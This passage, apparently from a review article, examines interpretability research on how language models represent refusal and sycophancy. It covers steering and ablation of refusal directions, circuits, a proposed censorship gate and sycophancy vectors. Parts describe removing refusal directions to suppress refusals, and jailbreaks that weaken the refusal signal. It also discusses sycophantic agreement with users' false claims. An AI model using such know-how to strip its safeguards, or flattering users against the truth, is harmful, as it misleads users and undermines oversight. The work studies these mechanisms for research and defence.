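| Hate speech and help with crimes | 0.92 |
| Indeterminate and unsupported requests | 0.80 |
| Hate speech and incomplete requests | 0.42 |
| General safety and incomplete requests | 0.13 |
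| Harmless prompts that look harmful, and incomplete requests | −0.06 |

The directions fall into two groups, one for harm and content policy and one for requests with something missing or impossible in them. Chance in the choice of prompts doesn't explain the differences, because when Joad and colleagues drew new sets of prompts of the same kind, the resulting directions had an average similarity of at least 0.95 with each other.

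Differences between the datasets might explain some of this result. For nine of the 11 kinds, the benign prompts came from a different dataset than the prompts the model should decline, so those directions also include whatever distinguishes the two datasets. The researchers checked the subject matter and found that every kind of refusal covered many topics, but that check doesn't cover length or phrasing.

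They next added each direction while the model read 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts. The table shows the percentages of harmful and benign prompts that Gemma refused, in that order, for five of the directions at three strengths.

| Direction | Strength 30 | Strength 60 | Strength 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 97 / 59 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 100 |
| Help with crimes | 98 / 66 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
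| Humanizing requests | 95 / 38 | 100 / 66 | 100 / 97 |
| Unsupported requests | 91 / 38 | 95 / 69 | 99 / 96 |
| Incomplete requests | 92 / 38 | 94 / 47 | 98 / 88 |

At the highest strength, all 11 directions made Gemma refuse nearly everything. At lower strengths they differed, as Joad and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix. But the humanizing direction at strength 60 had almost the same effect as the crime direction at strength 30. This suggests that both directions act on one control, the humanizing direction about half as strongly. The evidence is limited because Gemma refused over 90% of the harmful prompts in every cell of the table, which leaves little room for the directions to differ.

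The direction for incomplete requests was the weakest in both main models. At the highest strength used for Llama 3.1 8B, it made the model refuse 65% of harmful prompts and 70% of benign ones, while the harm-related directions made it refuse 98 to 100% of both.

Some of the paper's numbers don't match its text. According to the text, refusal rates start at 50% because the researchers chose the prompts so that the model would refuse half of each set. But the table for Llama lists rates of 44% and 26% without steering, and Gemma refused only 20 to 29% of the benign prompts at strength 10. The later rise in refusals is large enough that the mismatch doesn't change the main result, but it makes the effects of weak steering hard to interpret.

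### How the model refuses

The directions changed how the model worded its refusals more than how often it refused. Joad and colleagues give example replies to a question about how to steal money from an old lady. With the humanizing direction, the model replied that it was an AI, not a person. With the direction for unsupported requests, it replied that it had no body. The general safety direction produced a reply that theft is illegal and immoral. With the direction for incomplete requests, the model replied that it didn't understand and asked for more context.

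A request for more context is arguably not a refusal. The classifier that scored the replies agreed with the human consensus on 96% of responses in a validation test, but it sometimes counted clarifying questions as refusals when people disagreed about how to label them. Some of the apparent similarity between directions may therefore come from counting different kinds of non-answer as refusals.

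To check that the directions reflect the type of refusal and not the topic, the researchers rewrote prompts to call for a different type of refusal on the same topic. They built new directions from the rewritten prompts and steered Gemma with them on 50 harmful requests. In the clearest case, refusals that cited the model's limited abilities rose from 6 to 26. Three other rewrites raised the counts from 26 to between 30 and 33, and two had no measurable effect. The comparison was with the unsteered model, so it doesn't show how much of the change came from the rewriting. The original directions might have produced some of it.

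### A shared core and a long tail

To find out why such different directions have such similar effects, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders. For each kind of refusal, they ranked the features in three of Gemma's layers by how much more often each was active on harmful prompts that the model refused than on benign prompts that it answered. They kept the top 1,000 of 16,384 features in each layer and compared the 11 lists.

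Many features appeared in every list. The researchers call these a reusable core, with labels such as "harmful content requests" and "impossible knowledge requests". A long tail of features appeared in only a few lists and had more specific labels, such as threats and blackmail or requests to transcribe audio. In their interpretation, the core largely determines whether the model refuses, while the tail affects the topic and style of the refusal.

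The size of the core is uncertain. One table implies that between 878 and 893 features per layer appear in all 11 lists, but other tables show pairs of lists that share only 731 to 787 features. These figures cannot both be right, because any feature in all 11 lists must also be in every pair. An earlier version of the paper gave figures of 421 to 591, which are at least consistent with the pairwise overlaps. The lists are also long enough to include features that hardly distinguish the two sets of prompts, and most of the lists were made using benign prompts from the same pool, so some of the overlap may be unrelated to refusal.

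The labels are uncertain too. The researchers gave the same feature two different labels when they used different prompts. One was requests for missing or external content, and the other was requests for malware and for people's private information.

Steering provides better evidence for the core than counting features does. Vectors built by averaging the output directions of a few top features made Gemma refuse 71 to 100% of harmful prompts at the highest strength, while random sets of features had much weaker effects. The Llama results contradict the text's claim that stronger steering always increased refusals. As the strength rose, the vector for incomplete requests made Llama refuse 97%, then 92%, then 77% of harmful prompts.

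A small example shows how a shared core could make different directions work alike. Suppose there are three core features, represented by perpendicular directions, with activations *a*, *b* and *c*. A later layer adds them up, and the model refuses if

*a* + *b* + *c* > 0.8

Let the direction for harmful requests be (1, 1, 0) and the direction for incomplete requests be (0, 1, 1). Their dot product is 1 and each has length √2, so their cosine similarity is 0.5, in the middle of the typical range. Yet adding either one raises the total by 2 and causes a refusal. If *a* triggers moral language in other components and *c* triggers requests for context, the two refusals will be worded differently.

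The tail can make the directions look even less alike. If each vector also includes one feature of its own that doesn't affect the total, their similarity drops to 1/3, but adding either vector still raises the total by 2.

### Why adding works more often than removing

Adding almost any of the 11 directions causes refusals, but removing one often leaves other kinds of refusal intact. As with the crime-related direction in the toy model, this asymmetry doesn't prove that there is a second control, because the three-feature example produces it with only one. An incomplete request has the activation (0, 1, 1). Removing its component along (1, 1, 0) leaves (−0.5, 0.5, 1), whose total is 1, so the model still refuses. Doing the same to a harmful request at (1, 1, 0) leaves (0, 0, 0), so the model answers.

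The general reason is that adding is a more lenient test. Suppose a later layer measures the activation *h* along some direction *g*, and an experimenter works with a direction *v* of length one. The two interventions change that measurement by different amounts:

- adding α*v* changes it by α(*v* · *g*)
- removing *v* changes it by −(*h* · *v*)(*v* · *g*)

The experimenter can make α as large as necessary, so adding even a *v* that barely overlaps with *g* will work. But removing *v* can take away only what the prompt put along *v*. If *v* and *g* are poorly aligned, most of the signal along *g* may remain.

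The study's own removal results are mixed. In Gemma, removing a direction derived from safety prompts left at most 15% of refusals in each of the seven harm-related sets, but 34 to 45% in the sets of incomplete, indeterminate, unsupported and humanizing requests. Joad and colleagues say that 30 to 50% of non-safety refusals survived in all three models they tested this way, but their table supports that range only for Gemma. Only 11% of refusals of incomplete requests survived in Llama and 15% in Qwen, while Llama still refused 43% of one harm-related set. The researchers also chose these prompts because Gemma refused them, so Llama and Qwen might have answered some of them even without the removal.

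The results for Llama changed between versions of the paper. In the earlier version, Llama still refused 35 to 64% of harmful prompts no matter which of the tested directions was removed, and the researchers suggested that redundant paths were responsible. In the later table, the refusal rate is 15% or less in five of the seven harm-related sets, which removes much of the evidence for redundant paths.

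Other tables in the paper report how each of the 11 directions performed separately on a mixed set of refused prompts. In Gemma, ten of them each eliminated about 3% of refusals or less. If the set contained equal numbers of each kind of refusal, each kind would make up about 9% of it, so most of these directions failed to remove even their own kind. But in one Qwen model, the most effective of the 11 eliminated 92%. Some other single vectors eliminated most of Gemma's refusals, so the failures don't show that Gemma has more than one control for refusal.

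The steering results support the view that several kinds of refusal share a control. The removal results show that most of the measured directions are poor substitutes for whatever that control responds to, and they don't settle whether there are other controls.

### Cones of refusal directions

The 11 directions came from averages. Researchers can also search directly for vectors that control refusal, and such searches find many. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) looked in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models for groups of perpendicular vectors such that every mixture with no negative weights would control refusal. Such a set of mixtures is called a cone.

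Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, especially in smaller models. They suggest that larger models have more room for distinct directions because their residual streams have more entries (5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter one).

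A single control can produce a whole cone of refusal directions. In the three-feature example, adding any vector without negative entries raises the total, so the model has a three-dimensional cone of refusal directions but only one refusal score. More generally, if a later layer measures one direction *g*, five mutually perpendicular vectors can each have a cosine similarity of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with *g*. Adding enough of any one of them would cause refusals.

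Removal is harder to explain this way. Removing one of the five vectors would reduce a signal along *g* by only a fifth, yet Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing a single direction taken from the cones could greatly reduce refusals. Effects that spread between layers may partly explain this. The team tested a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means and found that removing either one weakened the other in later layers. Perpendicular vectors don't overlap at the layer where an experimenter intervenes, but later layers calculate new values from everything that is left.

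The researchers therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer examined. They found several refusal directions that approximately met this condition, although each was less effective than those before it. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together reduced refusals more than removing one did.

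Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that refusal has several independent mechanisms. Their evidence shows several independent influences, but these could still contribute to one decision. In the three-feature example, removing *a* has no effect on *c*, so the two are representationally independent, even though both contribute to the same total. Removing any one of the influences reduces refusals, so they are not simply backups for one another.

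Optimization can also find vectors that a model doesn't ordinarily use. The researchers showed that text could reduce the activation along one of their independent directions, but they had optimized the text to do so, so the result is little evidence of what ordinary prompts do. They also note that they trained all their directions toward the same target replies, which may have made it harder to find fully distinct mechanisms.

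### Recognizing harm and refusing

Different directions can also belong to successive steps of one process. A model might first represent a request as harmful and then use that representation to prepare a refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for these two steps by studying cases where harmfulness and refusal do not coincide, such as harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses.

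Zhao and colleagues compared activations at two positions, the last token of the user's request and the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the chat template's markers for the end of the user's turn. At the first position, activations for harmful requests that the model later accepted resembled those for other harmful requests. At the second, they resembled those for harmless requests that the model answered. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the reverse pattern. The researchers infer that the first position mainly represents harmfulness and the second mainly represents refusal.

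A difference in means at each position gives a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues report that the two directions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either one makes models refuse harmless requests, so the two can't be distinguished by counting refusals.

The researchers separated the two by changing the question. They described what a user wanted to do, such as make a cake or a bomb, and asked the model whether it could cause harm. The model was to answer "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no.

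| User wants to make | Without steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cake | No | Certainly (when added) | No |
| A bomb | Certainly | No (when subtracted) | No |

The harmfulness direction changed the answer as one would expect if it represented harm. The refusal direction didn't make the cake seem harmful, so Zhao and colleagues conclude that it triggers refusals without changing the model's judgment of the request.

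The bomb example suggests a simpler effect, that the refusal direction favors negative words. Adding it changed a correct "Certainly" to "No", even though "No" here means that making a bomb is harmless. In the discussion of their forum post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers accept that the direction may act shallowly, by directly eliciting words associated with refusal. They add that steering might sometimes make the model ignore the question and decline if they did not require one of the two answers.

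The evidence better supports the output-push account for this refusal direction. The harmfulness direction is a better candidate for a gate, because changing it alters how the model treats the request in more than one kind of reply. But neither experiment measured whether the answer to the original request was still present in later layers.

The two-step picture also helps explain the yoga example. Arditi and colleagues used sets of prompts that differed in both harmfulness and refusal, so their vector may combine the two. The harm-related part could explain why Gemma's response described yoga as dangerous, and the refusal part could explain why it didn't answer the question.

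*LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* also reports that harmfulness directions vary between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. The 11 different directions in the 2026 study by Joad and colleagues seem compatible with this. Joad and colleagues took their activations near the end of the prompt, where refusal should be easier to detect. Four of their categories are types of unsafe request from one dataset, and the directions for those four had similarities of 0.73 to 0.92. Most of the low similarities involved requests with missing information or impossible demands, which Zhao and colleagues did not study.

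Another result from Joad and colleagues is harder to reconcile with a single refusal signal. They compared harmful prompts that Gemma refused with harmful prompts it answered, and did the same for benign prompts. If refusal had one direction regardless of harm, the two differences would be nearly parallel, but their average cosine similarity was only about 0.28. The direction for benign refusals was less stable than the others when the sample changed, which may have lowered the figure. Even so, mistaken refusals may partly depend on a different representation from justified ones.

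Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks, prompts designed to bypass a model's refusals, weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely intact. A monitor can therefore use the harmfulness signal to detect these jailbreaks. In Qwen2, such a monitor correctly classified 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model. *HARC* (2026) instead fine-tunes models to couple the two directions, so that they are more likely to refuse requests they represent as harmful.

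## How a refusal signal spreads through the network

The experiments on refusal directions mostly compared a model's replies with and without a change to its activations. An added vector passes through ten or more layers of heads and neurons before the model replies, and accounts of steering disagree about what happens in those layers. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced the vector's path in three chat models in *What Drives Representation Steering?*.

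### A tenth of the connections

Cheng and colleagues steered models by adding or subtracting a difference-in-means vector at one middle layer, at every token of the prompt and the reply. Adding the vector made the models refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it suppressed refusals of harmful ones. The researchers then compared steered and unsteered runs on the same text. Wherever the most likely next token differed between the two runs, they estimated how much each connection contributed to the difference in logits. A connection runs from the output of one component to the input of a later one, such as from an attention head in layer 16 to the MLP in layer 20.

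To test the resulting circuit, they left the steering on but reset every connection outside the circuit to its unsteered value. The table shows how many connections they had to keep to preserve 85% of the effect.

| Model | Connections from the steering layer on | Connections needed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 8,790 | 900 | 10% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 124,441 | 13,500 | 11% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 195,865 | 16,100 | 8% |

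The connections outside the circuit carried almost none of the effect on their own. In Gemma and Llama, random sets of connections twice as large as the circuit recovered less than 10% of the effect.

The effect is therefore concentrated, but 13,500 connections is still a lot. The count also leaves out much of the computation, because the analysis treats each MLP, which contains thousands of neurons, as one component. A connection into an MLP could affect five of those neurons or all of them.

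Vectors that point in quite different directions can work through nearly the same circuit. For Gemma and Llama, Cheng and colleagues trained two more vectors at the same layer, one to make the desired replies more likely and one to make the model prefer them to undesired replies. The cosine similarities between the three vectors were 0.10 to 0.42, which correspond to angles of about 65 to 84 degrees. But for any two of the circuits, the larger one contained about 90% or more of the connections in the smaller one. A circuit found with one vector also preserved most of the effect of the others.

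The three vectors seem to share a small set of entries that matter for refusal and differ in the rest, which may explain how this is possible. In Gemma, the researchers set 84% of the difference-in-means vector's entries to zero, keeping those with the most influence on refusal, and the model still refused 99.5% of harmless requests. When they zeroed the same number of entries at random, it refused 12.5%. The three vectors had more of these influential entries in common than chance would predict. This pattern resembles the shared core and long tail that Joad and colleagues proposed for different kinds of refusal.

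Two features of the design make the overlap less surprising. The researchers used the difference-in-means vector to generate some of the training replies for the other two vectors, so the three are not fully independent. They also did not trace a vector for an unrelated behavior. Some connections may carry almost any change made at that layer, in which case part of the shared circuit is not specific to refusal.

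The result may not extend to other layers either. Sinii and colleagues found that their vectors for mathematical reasoning worked through different mechanisms depending on the layer they were added to.

### What attention heads pass on

An attention head assigns a weight to each earlier token, then passes on information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. Steering could change either step. To separate the two effects, Cheng and colleagues ran each model twice for every token of the reply. They recorded the attention weights in an unsteered run, then repeated the run with steering but forced every head to use the recorded weights. In another test, they froze the information that the heads pass on and let the weights change.

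They also tested the vector's direct effects by subtracting it from what the heads transmit or from the input to the MLPs. The table gives the percentage of harmless requests that each steered model refused.

| Intervention | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering only | 100 | 97 | 98 |
| Freeze where heads attend | 97 | 86 | 93 |
| Freeze what heads transmit | 43 | 1 | 51 |
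| Remove the vector from what heads transmit | 65 | 11 | 81 |
| Remove the vector from the input to MLPs | 71 | 47 | 38 |

Freezing where the heads attend reduced the vector's effect by about 9%, while freezing what they transmit reduced it by 64%. These figures are averages over this test and the reverse one, in which the vector suppressed refusals. A steered model attends to much the same words as before, but its heads pass on different information about them.

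This follows partly from adding the same vector to every token. Suppose a head gives token *j* the weight *a*ⱼ, and a matrix *W* converts each activation *h*ⱼ into what the head transmits. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the steered output is

Σ *a*ⱼ*W*(*h*ⱼ + α*v*) = Σ *a*ⱼ*Wh*ⱼ + α*Wv*

because the weights sum to 1. The added term, α*Wv*, is the same wherever the head attends. A natural refusal signal may be present at only a few tokens, and then it would matter whether later heads attend to them. In the experiments on unfamiliar names, Ferrando and colleagues added a direction only at the name, and later heads did change how much they attended to it.

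The table also helps test the output-push account. When the researchers froze what the heads transmit, the vector could still reach the output directly, yet Llama refused only 1% of harmless requests. In that model, the vector's direct effect on the logits is therefore not enough to cause refusal, and later components have to process the vector first.

But those components might only convert the vector into a push toward refusing words. Cheng and colleagues decoded *Wv* for individual heads into the words it favors. One of Gemma's trained vectors decoded to meaningless fragments on its own, but after it passed through a head in layer 16, its top words included "prohibition", "forbidding" and "safety", along with the programming term "DockStyle". A head in layer 17 did the opposite, removing harm-related concepts. None of these tests measured whether the model had stopped computing its ordinary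 answer, so they can't distinguish a gate from an output push that passes through several components.

### The unexplained role of the MLPs

About half of the most important connections in each model led into MLPs. Removing the vector from the MLPs' input reduced the effect by 45%, and removing it from what the heads transmit reduced it by 47%. The MLP test left in place any changes that reached the MLPs through other components, so the MLPs' full role may be larger. Cheng and colleagues did not look inside the MLPs, which they name as a limitation. This matters because the narrow rules found in arithmetic are MLP neurons, so if refusal steering switches such rules on or off, the evidence should be inside the MLPs.

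Other studies disagree about how much the MLPs contribute. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues, 2026) examined the layers before the steering point, where the model builds its own refusal signal. In four models, removing the refusal direction from the outputs of 28 to 48% of the earlier attention and MLP blocks had nearly the same effect as removing it from the whole residual stream. Attention blocks made the largest individual contributions. MLP contributions were smaller and more spread out, and two MLPs in Qwen3-4B wrote against the refusal direction.

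By contrast, *C-ΔΘ* (2026) reports that MLP outputs had the strongest estimated influence on refusal in every model and category of harm it analyzed. Siu and colleagues measured how much each block adds along one direction up to a middle layer, while *C-ΔΘ* looked for influence on refusal throughout the network. MLPs could therefore add little to the signal and still play a large part in turning it into a refusal.

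Siu and colleagues also report that about half of the refusal vector's entries carry its effect. They kept the largest entries until these made up 95% of the vector's squared length, which took 51 to 54% of the entries. A vector with random entries drawn from a bell curve would need about 55%, so the result doesn't support their interpretation that refusal lines up with particular entries of the residual stream.

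### One signal, different machinery

A shared signal feeding separate computations is easier to see in a multilingual model. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied Sarvam-30B, which handles English and the major Indian languages. In most of its layers, 128 smaller networks called experts replace the single MLP, and the model sends each token through only a few of them.

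In layer 11, the directions that separate harmful from harmless requests were nearly the same in every language, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 between English and the Indian languages. English and each Indian language also shared five to seven of the ten experts whose use was most closely associated with harmful requests, but at most two by the last layer. This fits a common representation with different local rules behind it, although the association doesn't show that those experts cause the refusals.

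It may also explain why multilingual models often refuse a harmful request in English but comply with it in another language. Kompella and Mahajan found that Sarvam-30B detects the harm in both cases but does not always turn the detection into a refusal.

The signal also takes time to work. When Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction at layer 10 in a single run, it raised the log probability of a refusal token by 1.7 as read from that layer. The increase shrank to 0.6 by layer 14 and was gone at the output. But when they added the direction again for every new token, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously accepted and only 4% of benign ones. A random direction of the same length changed about 13% of the replies to harmful requests.

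Refusal in Sarvam-30B seems to build up as the model writes. The model writes out its reasoning before it replies, and Kompella and Mahajan caution that models that don't do this may behave differently.

An analysis of the last layers found that experts in the final layer raised the logit of a refusal token, while attention in the same layer lowered it. Halving that attention block's output made the model refuse about half of the harmful requests it had previously accepted, with little loss of fluency. Editing the individual heads that seemed responsible had no effect, which suggests that many heads together lower the logit.

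The reason for a refusal may emerge in later layers than the refusal itself. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared refusals due to ignorance with refusals due to harm, using 213 sets of closely matched prompts. For example, one prompt might ask for the phone number of someone who doesn't exist, and another for a real person's private number. The directions for the two kinds of refusal were most alike between a quarter and halfway through the network, with cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79. Differences related to uncertainty or safety policy became prominent mainly in the upper layers.

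Son and colleagues call this "commit-then-specify". The idea would fit the yoga example, where Gemma gave its own reason for refusing. However, similarity between directions in early layers doesn't prove that the model has already committed to refusing in those layers.

### A proposed gate for political censorship

The studies so far followed a signal that researchers had added or removed. Frank (*How Alignment Routes*, 2026) looked for the components that start the signal in ordinary runs, using political censorship and harmful requests as test cases. Chinese models are useful for studying censorship because China requires AI providers to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability (*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, 2026).

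Frank proposes this sequence for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B:

1. By layers 15 and 16, the activations distinguish politically sensitive prompts from similar prompts on other subjects.
2. One attention head in layer 17, the "gate", attends to the sensitive word and starts a signal that favors refusal. On a matched prompt without a sensitive word, it attends to punctuation.
3. Heads in later layers, especially 22 and 23, amplify the signal. They attend mostly to formatting tokens, so they seem to build on what earlier components have written rather than read the sensitive word themselves.

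To measure the gate's influence, Frank used 120 pairs of sensitive and control prompts. The model first answered the control prompt, and Frank then measured how much less likely the same answer was after the sensitive prompt. If *L* is the average negative log probability of that answer's tokens, the gap is

*G* = *L*(sensitive) − *L*(control)

Replacing the head's activation in the sensitive run with its activation from the control run shows how much of the gap depends on the head. Doing the reverse in the control run shows how much of a gap the head can create on its own.

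| Model | Necessity, share of gap | Sufficiency, share of gap | Later heads weakened by removing the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

Replacing the gate's activation in Qwen closed just over 1% of the gap. This small effect is unlikely to be due to chance, since none of 10,000 randomized versions of the data produced a combined result as large. But Frank made these replacements for only ten of Qwen's 1,152 heads, so there may be a stronger candidate among the others.

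The gap also measures refusal only loosely. A model is unlikely to respond to a question about one event with an answer about another, even if it has no policy on either. Qwen refused only nine of 120 political prompts, including all eight about Tiananmen. Much of the gap may therefore reflect differences in subject matter, which would make it hard to judge the gate's share of the refusal mechanism from these percentages.

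The evidence that later heads depend on the gate is somewhat better. In a small check with 20 prompt pairs, removing Qwen's gate weakened the later heads by 10.5% on average. Removing other heads at similar depths weakened the later heads by 3.9% on average and 7.7% at most. As in Cheng and colleagues' work, the MLPs are the main gap in the explanation. They supplied about 23% of the direct contribution to the refusal signal in Qwen, and on one measure the most important MLP layers had larger effects than the gate.

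### Whether "gate" is the right word

Frank found that Phi-4-mini refused all 30 harmful requests both before and after the head was ablated. A larger test, in which people scored the replies, gave a similar result. If the head controlled refusal, the model should have stopped refusing without it.

| Heads ablated in Phi-4-mini | Refusals |
|---|---|
| None | 33 of 33 |
| The proposed gate | 32 of 33 |
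| Five heads in the gate's layer | 30 of 33 |
| Ten heads across several layers | 8 of 33 |

In Gemma, even ablating the whole group of candidate heads reduced refusals only from 30 to 29 out of 30.

Frank calls the gate "an upstream trigger, not a self-contained refusal mechanism". On this view, the gate helps start a cascade, and later heads and MLPs carry most of the signal to the output. This fits the internal measurements, but even "trigger" may be too strong for Phi. If the model refuses almost every time without the head, something else must be able to start the refusal.

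The result for ten heads suggests that the gate is one contributor among many, like a single neuron in Llama's arithmetic circuit. The heads could instead be backups for one another, like the inputs to a logical OR, but replacing a single head's activation produced small changes in the measured gap, which is easier to explain if the heads' contributions add up.

All of this is consistent with the gating account, in which the control is a shared representation and not a single head. In Frank's experiments, adding or subtracting the direction for political sensitivity in Qwen's residual stream, at the layer where the signal forms, changed how often the model refused. On the Tiananmen prompts, subtracting enough of it lowered refusals from 100% to zero. The direction combines the outputs of many components and affects many later ones, so changing it can have effects that changing a single head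 can't.

### Detecting a topic and responding to it

Frank uses the word "routing" for whatever turns the detection of a sensitive topic into a particular kind of response. A companion study, *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026), shows why detection alone isn't enough. Four models each gave 32 replies to a set of 16 politically sensitive prompts in Chinese, and people classified the replies. A reply could belong to more than one class. The table compares these classifications with how well a linear probe recognized sensitive prompts in a category it had not seen in training.

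| Model | Probe accuracy | Accurate | Propaganda | Evasion | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99% | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 94% | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% |
| GLM-4-9B | 95% | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% |
| Phi-4-mini | 99% | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% |

Political sensitivity was about equally readable in all four models, but one mostly repeated propaganda and another mostly gave accurate answers.

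Testing the probes on unseen categories was essential because a probe reached 100% accuracy on its training prompts even when Frank shuffled the labels at random. This happened because 48 prompts are easy to separate in a space with thousands of dimensions. With shuffled labels, accuracy on held-out prompts fell to about 50%.

The four models also differ in their factual knowledge, which might explain some of the differences in their answers. A comparison within one model avoids this problem. GLM-Z1, a reasoning model from the maker of GLM-4, answered all 32 sensitive prompts accurately in English, including those about Tiananmen, but refused Chinese prompts about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong. The language of the prompt therefore affected whether the model gave facts it had learned.

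Counting refusals would miss most of the censorship in the table, since the two models with the most propaganda never refused. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found in an audit that DeepSeek blocked only 12 of 646 sensitive topics outright, but left out critical language or substituted approved framing in other answers.

To test whether the detected signal affects the response, Frank removed the political direction from four models. The refusals stopped, which supports the idea that the signal helps cause them. Frank also reports that GLM, DeepSeek and Phi then answered accurately, but across the three models accurate replies rose only from 15 to 17 out of 32, and evasive ones fell only from six to four.

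In Qwen3-8B, the same intervention caused the model to describe the wrong event in 39% of its replies, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen. Frank concludes that Qwen's political direction carries factual knowledge as well as a policy, which would mean that control and content are not fully separate in this model.

But the intervention was much stronger than an ordinary ablation. Frank subtracted between 2 and 20 times the activation's component along the direction, which reverses the component instead of removing it. 19% of the replies were incoherent. The forced-state account could therefore explain some of the errors, but it can't easily explain all of them, because the same procedure with a direction for harmful requests never made the model describe the wrong event.

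## Sycophancy: agreement, praise and a user's stated opinion

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user even when this makes its answers less accurate. Control and content are harder to separate in sycophancy than in refusal. A model can open a refusal with the same words whatever the request, but to give in to a user it has to produce the answer that user prefers, so it needs some signal that identifies that answer.

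### A single sycophancy vector

Researchers first looked for a single direction that would make a model more or less sycophantic about everything. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) used multiple-choice questions in which one answer was sycophantic. They ran Llama 2 Chat on each question twice, once with the letter of the sycophantic answer appended and once with the other letter. The steering vector was the average difference between the two runs' activations at the appended letter.

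In their best-known example, a user suggests eating only dessert. Adding the vector at layer 13 made the model call this a great idea, while subtracting the vector made it reply that it could not recommend such a diet.

The average effects were much smaller than in this example. In the 7-billion-parameter model, free-form answers scored 0.58 for sycophancy on a ten-point scale without steering, 0.26 with the vector subtracted and 1.26 with it added. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the average probability of the sycophantic choice was 63% without steering. Subtracting the vector lowered it to 56%, but adding the vector also lowered it, to 60%.

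Researchers also hoped that the direction was related to honesty in general. The 2023 post *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering* reported that a vector made from opinion questions also changed scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and inferred that sycophancy and untruthfulness share a direction. Panickssery and colleagues found that subtracting their sycophancy vector improved TruthfulQA scores only slightly.

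### Sycophantic and genuine agreement

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, tested whether sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and sycophantic praise have separate directions. A model shows sycophantic agreement if it says that 18 − 12 is 5 because the user believes so. If the user believes the answer is 6 and the model says 6, that is genuine agreement. Sycophantic praise is flattery such as "You are brilliant", whether the user is right or wrong. To avoid mistaking ignorance for sycophancy, the researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly at least 80% of the time when the user gave no opinion.

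The direction for each behavior was the mean activation at the end of replies that showed it minus the mean at the end of all other replies. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. They began to separate around layer 10, and by layer 25 their similarity was about 0.07. From layer 30 on, they partly realigned. The direction for praise had a similarity below 0.2 with both at every layer. Four other models showed the same pattern.

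Vennemeyer and colleagues then steered with each direction. The table gives the average change across layers, in percentage points.

| Model | Direction | Change in that behavior | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
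| Llama 3.1 8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

The two agreement results are weaker evidence than they look. Because the model knew all the answers, it started out agreeing with every correct claim and almost no incorrect ones. When the researchers added the sycophantic direction, only sycophantic agreement could rise. When they subtracted the genuine direction, genuine agreement could fall, but sycophantic agreement was already near zero. A single direction for agreement of any kind would have produced both results.

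A test on TruthfulQA questions avoids most of this problem, because there the unsteered model agreed with the user's misinformation in 49.8% of its replies. Steering with the sycophantic direction had small effects, mainly on this kind of agreement. Subtracting the direction lowered agreement with misinformation by 4.5 points and correct agreement by only 0.2. Adding it raised agreement with misinformation by 2.9 points and correct agreement by 0.1. Correct agreement could have risen more, since adding the genuine direction raised it by 2.9 points.

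Selective steering still does not require a representation specific to sycophancy. Suppose the activation at the end of a reply contains a vector *A* if the reply agrees with the user and −*A* if it disagrees, plus a vector *T* if the reply is true and −*T* if it is false. Genuine agreement is then *A* + *T* and sycophantic agreement is *A* − *T*. The two kinds of disagreement, correct and incorrect, are −*A* + *T* and −*A* − *T*. If all four are equally common, subtracting the average of the other three from each kind of agreement gives

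sycophantic direction = (4/3)(*A* − *T*)

genuine direction = (4/3)(*A* + *T*)

If *A* and *T* are at right angles, the cosine similarity between these two directions is

(|*A*|² − |*T*|²) / (|*A*|² + |*T*|²)

In early layers, before the model has computed whether the reply is true, *T* is short and the similarity is close to 1. The similarity falls to 0.07 when *T* is about 93% as long as *A*. Two general-purpose features, one for agreement and one for truth, would therefore produce the measured pattern.

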